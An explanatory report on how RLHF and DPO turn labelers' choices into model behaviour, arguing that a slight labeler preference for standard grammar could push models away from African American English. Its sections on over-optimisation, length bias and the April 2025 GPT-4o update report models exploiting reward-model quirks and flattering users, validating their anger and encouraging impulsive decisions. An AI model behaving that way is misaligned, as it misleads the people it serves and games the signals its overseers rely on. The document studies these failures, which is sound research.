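# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety training: whose norms it teaches and how it treats dialect

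## Background: preference training and dialect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. It became the standard way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant after two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Developers use it to make a model useful and to stop it from producing text that hurts people or helps someone hurt them. The second aim is called harmlessness, and what counts as harmless in practice depends on who judges the answers. Dialect is a good case for studying this, because people who do not speak a dialect often mistake it for carelessness or rudeness.

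### From predicting text to following instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This stage does not train the model to follow instructions. On a web page of exam questions, one question usually leads to another, so a pretrained model given a question may well respond with a second question instead of an answer. For the same reason, it may continue an abusive forum thread with more abuse. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

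The method has three stages. First, paid workers called labelers write example answers to prompts, and a language model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Next, the labelers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, which record which of two answers the labeler preferred. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a single score. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score well.

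The labelers' judgment therefore reaches the finished assistant indirectly. They work from written instructions, but the reward model is trained only on their choices. It can learn any regularities those choices contain, including ones that nobody intended.

### How the method reached language

RLHF was applied to games and simulated robots before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot whose body is very unlike a human's. A formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write, but a person can easily say which of two clips looks more like one. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations.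 A reward function learned from their choices was then used to train the system. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time was enough for each task in the main experiments.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labelers chose among continuations of stories and among summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers added a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's answers drift from the starting model's. Without it, the policy produced high-scoring gibberish like "easily easily easily".

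In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, preference training unintentionally taught a summarising model to copy. The model lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Nobody had told the labelers to reward copying, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that they were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to satisfy that test.

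The other mishap was a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever the labelers disliked. The instructions for one of the story tasks had told them to treat "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as strongly negative. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. This shows that the reward model had learned a norm of decency from people's choices, and had learned it well enough that flipping the reward trained the policy to do the opposite. The written instructions did not define "offensive", so labelers had to supply much of the meaning themselves.

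Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with the copying problem by managing the labelers more closely, with detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and monitoring of agreement throughout. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. The researchers were now explicit that they were aiming for summaries that were good "according to our judgments". That target is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts, but it is more contentious when the question is whether an answer is harmful.

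The two 2022 papers took that step in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that follows instructions of every kind, and labelers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labelers put helpfulness first during training and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

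Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remark that InstructGPT included no harmlessness training. That is accurate if it means a separate stage or dataset, but OpenAI's labelers did consider biased and toxic language when they ranked answers. Bai and colleagues collected a separate dataset for harmlessness. In one task, labelers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. The first batch of data held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

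(Bai and colleagues write "crowdworker" for labeler and "preference model" for reward model. The things are the same.)

Bai and colleagues mostly let the labelers decide what counted as harmful, interpreting the word "as they see fit". They did so because their goal was to test a training technique, and they hoped that varied intuitions would average out into something sensible. Whether that happens depends on which intuitions the labelers share. People with very different views on crimes such as bank robbery can still agree, without discussing it, on what sounds uneducated.

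### What a dialect is

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own consistent grammar, sounds and vocabulary. Everyone speaks at least one, including newsreaders. African American English (AAE) is a variety that many Black Americans speak. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of over 30 million speakers. According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, AAE is a native variety for some speakers and a second one for others, and its regional forms differ but share a common core.

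Not all African Americans speak African American English, and probably nobody uses every one of its features all the time. In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, the linguist Rickford (1997) reports that the features are more common among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among adolescents than the middle-aged, and in street conversation than in sermons or writing.

Rickford was writing after a public row that began in December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, recognised the speech of many of its African American students, which it called Ebonics, and proposed using it to teach them Standard English. Much of the country responded with ridicule, calling the dialect lazy, broken or slang. Linguists disagreed, and the *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural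 speech varieties".

A dialect is "rule-governed" if its speakers follow rules, mostly without knowing it, that permit some forms and forbid others. Rickford's best example concerns the charge of laziness. AAE speakers often drop a final consonant after another consonant, so that *test* becomes *tes* and *hand* becomes *han*. But they don't shorten *pant* to *pan*, as they would if the cause were laziness. The final consonant can be dropped only when both consonants are voiced (the vocal cords vibrate, as in *n* and *d*) or both are voiceless (as in *s* and *t*), and *pant* has one of each.

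### Three features of AAE

Grammar matters more than sound for a language model because the model processes the dialect as written text. Three grammatical features recur in research on the subject.

Habitual *be* marks something that happens regularly. *He be runnin* means that he is usually running, whereas *he runnin* means that he is running now. APiCS Online's *African American English/Uses of the habitual marker* gives the example *She be telling people she eight*, which means that she is always telling people she is eight. Standard American English has no verb form for this and needs an adverb such as *usually* or *always*. It is a grammatical mistake in AAE to use habitual *be* with no habit in mind, as when someone says *he be runnin* only to mean that a man is running past the window at that moment.

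The same example omits the copula, the linking verb *be*. AAE can omit *is* or *are* in many sentences where standard English requires it, as in *she eight*. Labov's *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula* (1969) combined formal grammar with quantitative analysis to work out when this happens. His rule, as Frassica (2009) summarises it, was that AAE can delete the verb wherever standard English can contract it. Standard English can contract *she is tired* to *she's tired*, and AAE allows *she tired*. But standard English can't contract *yes, she is* to *yes, she's*, and AAE can't shorten it to *yes, she* either.

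The rule turned out to need revision because *How old you think his baby*, an example in teaching slides from CSLI Publications (2003), is good AAE even though no one can end the full version with a contracted *his baby's*. Bender concluded in a doctoral thesis that the missing copula is a matter of sentence structure, not pronunciation as Labov had held. Both accounts assume that speakers follow a rule rather than make random errors, so this report does not need to choose between them. The choice between using the verb and omitting it also has a pattern. In *Linguistic Constraints on Children's Overt Marking of BE by Dialect and Age*, Roy, Oetting and Moland (2012) list person, number, tense and grammatical function among the influences on that choice in adult speakers.

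Negative concord is the use of more than one negative word to express a single negation. Masis, Eggleston and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating grammatical variation in African American English on Twitter*, give the example *I ain't done nothing like that before*, which in standard English would be *I haven't done anything like that before*. Spanish also forms ordinary negative sentences this way, so the schoolroom rule that two negatives make a positive does not hold for all languages. Wu and colleagues found that negative concord triggered a bias towards standard English in all six language models they tested.

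AAE is distinct from grammatical error, slang and informal register. The essay *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* rejects the popular view that AAE is English plus some slang and a lot of bad grammar. An error breaks the rules of the variety a person is speaking, and *she eight* breaks none of AAE's rules. Slang is a small, changing set of words, such as *chillin* in the 1990s. Every dialect has some, and AAE would keep its grammar without it. Informal register, the relaxed style people use with friends, is the easiest of the three to confuse with dialect because AAE features are more common in informal talk. But speakers of the standard use *gonna* and *dunno* when they relax, without adopting habitual *be*.

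### "Standard" as a status

Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that American schools, offices and publishers treat as neutral. It has that status for social and political reasons, not because it is more logical or expressive, and it marks habitual action less precisely than African American English does. Social and political considerations also determine what counts as a language. The Linguistic Society of America points out that Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while mutually unintelligible varieties of Chinese are considered dialects of one language.

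The difference in status is still real. Rickford grants that society stigmatises nonstandard dialects and that people who cannot shift to the standard are less likely to do well at school and at work. The Society's resolution also states that learning the standard has benefits. A linguist can hold that AAE is grammatically equal to SAE and still want every child in Oakland to master both.

AAE is also called African American Language (AAL), African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Ebonics and, in older work, Vernacular Black English. Some writers reserve "vernacular" for the more informal end of the range. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) prefer AAL and replace SAE with White Mainstream English (WME) to emphasize how white Americans' speech habits came to count as neutral. They acknowledge that no term is perfect, since white Americans do not all talk alike. The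 word "standard" has a different problem, because it can sound like a judgment of quality.

Rickford ran a small, informal test in which he gave the sentence *She bin married*, with stress on *bin*, to 25 white and 25 African American people and asked whether the woman was still married. In AAE, the sentence means that she is married and has been for a long time. Of the African Americans, 23 said she was still married, compared with 8 of the white participants. The sentence is probably even easier to misunderstand in writing, which doesn't show the stress. Suppose it appears in a prompt, and a labeler has to choose between an answer that takes the woman to be married and one that takes her to be divorced. A labeler who reads it as most of the white group did would choose the wrong answer in good faith, and the reward model would be trained to score that answer higher. This error comes only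 from misunderstanding the sentence, and a labeler's background has far more room to influence judgments of politeness or offence.

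## How labelers' choices train a reward model and a language model

### The data behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is one of the best-documented cases of RLHF, and it used surprisingly little human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labelers. Labelers also wrote most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. The researchers turned some labeler-written instructions into several training examples each, so there were fewer than 13,000 distinct tasks.

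For the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of which came from customers. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training pairs too closely to do well on new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. To save money, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

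The reward model had 6 billion parameters and began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The researchers removed its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and trained the network to output a single number instead. They didn't use a reward model with 175 billion parameters because it could be unstable in training. The 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning all came from customers. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

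### The pairwise loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on an example, and training adjusts the model to make it small. Suppose a labeler saw two answers to a prompt x, chose y⁺ and passed over y⁻. The reward model's loss on this pair is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y to prompt x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between the two scores, it gives the predicted probability that the labeler chose y⁺. This probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the labeler's actual choice. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking. The assumption that choices depend on score gaps in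 this way is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

Suppose that 100 labelers compare answers A and B, and 73 of them choose A. If the reward model scores the two equally, its average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 1, the loss falls to 0.58. But if it scores A higher by 3, the loss rises to 0.86, because the model then assigns too low a probability to B, which 27 labelers chose. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.73, at a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

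In practice, the reward model almost always trains on one vote for each of many different pairs, rather than 100 votes on a single pair, so it has to generalise from what those pairs have in common. If labelers choose polite answers slightly more often than blunt ones, politeness raises the score slightly.

### What the score means

Only the differences between scores affect the loss. If the reward model added 5 to its score for every answer to a prompt, its predictions would stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0, but another zero point would have worked equally well. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score. For example, labelers would choose an answer that scores 2 over one that scores 1 about 73% of the time.

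Bai and colleagues checked whether predictions like this come true. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, so predictions made with 73% confidence came true about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Bai and colleagues concluded that the score can be trusted to predict what users will prefer, as long as the labelers represent those users well and the scores stay within the tested range.

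The first of those conditions is hard to meet. If a second pool of 100 people compared the same two answers and only 40 chose A, the best gap for that pool would be ln(0.40/0.60), about −0.4, and B would outrank A. A reward model trained on either pool would accurately reflect that pool's choices, but it wouldn't measure how good the answers are, because the loss depends only on which answers people chose and has no term for truth or kindness. A single reward model trained on both pools would learn a gap somewhere between the two.

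### The objective for the policy

The reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy is called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It makes answers with better scores than expected more probable and answers with worse ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of ln π(t)

The first average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is positive if the policy is more likely than the starting model to give that answer. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes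 this divergence.

Developers apply this penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

In the last term, t is ordinary text from the pretraining data and γ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. They call this loss of skill an "alignment tax". Continuing to train on a little pretraining text reduced the tax without much effect on labelers' preferences. Raising β instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost skills.

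The formulas have changed very little since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents the same pairwise loss and the same objective with a KL penalty, but without the pretraining term.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

If we leave out the pretraining term, we can solve the objective exactly. The ideal policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

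where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers to x add up to 1. In words, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Dividing by β matters a great deal here because developers usually choose a β well below 1.

The same answer could be worded in SAE as *He is usually at work by eight* or in AAE as *He be at work by eight*. If the starting model uses each wording half the time and labelers choose the SAE wording 55% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the SAE wording by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and so uses that wording 88% of the time.

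So a 55/45 preference among labelers becomes an 88/12 split in the model's outputs. With β = 1, the ideal policy would have matched the labelers' 55/45 split, and any smaller β exaggerates it. This can happen even if no labeler strongly dislikes AAE and those who favour SAE on a given occasion do so for different reasons.

Moving from 50/50 to 88/12 raises the average reward by about 0.076 and adds a penalty of about 0.033, for a net gain of about 0.043. Going all the way to 100% would raise the reward by 0.1 but add a penalty of 0.069, for a smaller net gain of 0.031. The penalty therefore preserves only a little of the AAE wording.

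A 50/50 start is generous to AAE. If the starting model used the AAE wording once in 20 answers, the same gap and the same β would cut that to about once in 140. (The arithmetic is symmetrical, so a pool of labelers who slightly preferred AAE would push the policy just as hard in the other direction. The gap of 0.2 is invented for the example, and the size of real gaps is a matter for measurement.)

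The exaggeration also depends on the convention of using the reward model's score directly as the reward. The score was designed to predict choices, and Bai and colleagues admit that there is "no good reason" to use it this way. They did so because earlier work had. A developer who cared more about preventing very bad answers than about improving decent ones could transform the score first, for example to penalise bad behaviour more heavily, which would change the ideal policy.

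### Why real training stops short

Actual policies don't reach this optimum. Finding it directly would require computing Z(x), a sum over every possible answer to a prompt, which takes far too much computation. PPO approaches it in small steps, using only the answers the policy produces. The policy is one network with shared parameters, so it can't set the odds for each sentence separately. Training can also easily miss a 0.2 gap in score for wording among the much larger differences that come from content.

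Developers also stop training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1, which is about the difference in reward between two answers when labelers split 52.5 to 47.5.

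With β that low, the ideal policy in the dialect example would practically never use the AAE wording, since its odds would shrink by a factor of exp(200). Bai and colleagues' training did not reach that ideal policy. The reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of the run, which they took as a sign that the policy was mostly still close to its starting point. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction in which training pushes a policy but not to how far the policy moves, so nobody can work out a deployed model's treatment of dialect from its β.

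### Evidence that the method works

RLHF was very successful at training a model to give answers that labelers prefer. According to Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers 85 ± 3% of the time over those of GPT-3, which is the same size. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put examples of instruction-following in its prompt, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

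The test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change much. They also hired new labelers who had contributed nothing to the training data and who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by a group it had not seen. Two training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have. The small drop for unseen labelers is encouraging, but all the groups in that test came from the same team of about 40 contractors, so it gives little information about people who differ from that team.

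### Over-optimisation

The reward model can become unreliable if training optimizes the policy too heavily against it. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second only to check its answers. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the first reward model than on the second because it had begun to exploit quirks of the first. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem than smaller ones.

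Labelers' comparisons of policy snapshots from different stages of training also showed that the policy improved, but less than the reward model had predicted. Bai and colleagues responded by collecting fresh comparisons of their newest models' answers and retraining about once a week, so that the reward model could learn from examples of the high-scoring answers it had rated inaccurately. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, labelers preferred the policy whose reward model had been trained partly on these newer comparisons.

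Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the effect properly, and for that they needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute, treating its scores as the truth by definition. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. As training went on, the smaller model's score kept climbing, while the "true" score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

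R = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the real gain from training, and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing.

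Some of this is due to chance. If a score is an answer's true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose errors happened to be favourable. But Gao and colleagues show that when both true quality and error follow a bell curve, selecting for favourable errors slows the gain in true quality without ever reversing it. They observed a reversal, so either the errors did not follow a bell curve or the policy was finding answers that the reward model systematically misjudged.

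Their experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence. By this law, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. Collecting more data lets a developer safely allow the policy to drift further, but the safe amount of drift grows very slowly.

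None of these tests would detect a prejudice that the labelers share. Both halves of Bai and colleagues' data came from the same workers. If those workers slightly favoured standard grammar, both reward models would learn to favour it, and they would still agree. Bai and colleagues concede in general terms that the two models' failures may be correlated. Gao and colleagues' design treats the large reward model's scores as the truth, so it can't detect that model's biases. Over-optimisation is a failure to give labelers what they want, so a policy that drops a dialect because labelers mildly disliked it would pass.

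### Length bias

Length is the clearest example of a superficial feature that affects the reward model's score. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three sets of preference data: human labels on answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and preferences generated by a language model (RLCD). In each case, PPO raised the reward and made the answers longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had improved within each group.

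They then ran PPO again, replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers based only on how close they came to a target number of tokens. Win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Data | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
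| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on thousands of preferences. But language models rather than people decided the win rates, and Singhal and colleagues note that these judges may have a length bias of their own. The policies trained on length alone also did more than pad their answers. On WebGPT their answers averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers but a win rate of 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

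Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length bias to the reward models. The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward model's scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often removed the correlation on WebGPT but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is close to chance, so the model had apparently learned little besides length.

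The same thing happens with safety data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score in a reward model trained on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this correlation as spurious and reduces it with a training method based on causal inference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often do prefer more detailed answers, which are longer. A reward model that ignored length completely might therefore predict people's choices less well.

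Length has probably received so much attention because it is easy to count, but reward models pick up other features of style too. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. The model replied, for example, that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Bai and colleagues noticed that labelers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Their reward models also gave a much higher score to a fluent, detailed and subtly wrong account of American presidential elections than to an honest admission of ignorance.

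In all these cases, labelers or reward models treat how an answer looks as evidence of how good it is. Grammar and spelling are as visible as length, so a reward model could learn to prefer standard grammar in the same way. The length studies can't show whether reward models actually do this.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, a reward signal based on user approval helped make ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, noticeably more sycophantic. The change came with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version the next day.

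OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what may have made a ChatGPT update sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are reasonable evidence, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several other changes in the update may have contributed, the episode does not show how much the new signal mattered on its own.

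OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated test results were generally good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The trial measured roughly the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded, so its positive results aren't surprising.

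OpenAI also had a written rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Such a rule affects a model only through training or the instructions the model receives, and in this case the reward evidently had more influence than the rule.

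The account also shows how the method has changed since 2022. OpenAI now combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so a bias in human preferences could have more or less influence than it did in InstructGPT. The account does not give the weights. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

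### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs in one step. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy given above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

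The awkward quantity Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Since the pairwise loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the starting model but no reward model:

loss = −ln σ( β · ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the answer the labeler chose relative to the one they rejected. It makes the largest adjustments where the policy ranks the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did as well as PPO or better. DPO is also much simpler to run, because it doesn't require training a reward model or generating new answers during training.

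DPO pursues the same goal by a different procedure. It uses the same kind of preference pairs, assumes the same Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, and has the same ideal policy. It also keeps the KL penalty, but not as a separate deduction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as built in through the reference model, which is the starting model π₀ in the loss.

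Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Quality followed the same kind of curve Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

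A researcher studying dialect can give a separate reward model the same answer in SAE and in AAE and compare the scores before any policy learns from them. With DPO, the researcher has to calculate the implied reward from the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to each answer.

DPO gives the same result in the dialect example. If labelers choose the SAE wording over the AAE wording 55% of the time, β is 0.1, and the starting model uses the two wordings equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy uses the SAE wording 88% of the time.

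## Whose preferences the data record

A few dozen people made most of the choices behind the "human preferences" in each of the two 2022 papers. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name four groups that the phrase covers.

### The four groups behind InstructGPT

The preferences in the data are first of all those of the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues count the labelers' pay, their instructions and who employed them among the influences on those preferences.

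The second group is the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. The instructions do not mention dialect, but a labeler could easily take that question as guidance on tone as well as usefulness, and expect a customer assistant to write Standard American English.

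OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so the training served what they wanted from a language model. This could differ from what the people using their products wanted. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants users to spend as much time as possible on a platform. Labelers could not correct for this because they could not see what a prompt was for.

The last group is everyone else the model might affect, whom OpenAI did not consult. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the customer base towards their networks. An AAE speaker who later used a product built on InstructGPT was most likely among the people OpenAI did not consult.

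### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates had to pass a screening test. The researchers flagged prompts and answers as sensitive if they could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, judgemental or political, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same ones. They also compared the candidates' rankings of answers with their own, and graded the candidates' replies to sensitive prompts. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

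OpenAI sensibly used this test to find people who would notice offensive text, but candidates who often disagreed with the researchers about what is offensive were unlikely to be hired. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not legally hire by demographic group. Instead, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and considered their answers.

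Of the nineteen labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which probably means four, four and three people. Two respondents were Black, but one respondent was Zimbabwean and only about three were American, so the survey may not include any African Americans.

Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added some from Upwork. At one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations with the model and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, so they did not select for agreement with their own judgments. The resulting "select" group of about 30 workers regularly received the high-priority tasks.

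| | OpenAI (19 respondents) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% (2 people) | 9% (10 people) | 4% (1 person) |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |

(OpenAI's respondents could give more than one ethnicity.)

The numbers are too small to show that selecting for writing caused the fall from 10 Black workers in 115 to 1 in 28. If the select group had been drawn at random from a population that was 8.7% Black, it would have contained one Black worker or none more than a quarter of the time. The share of white workers was also lower in the select group.

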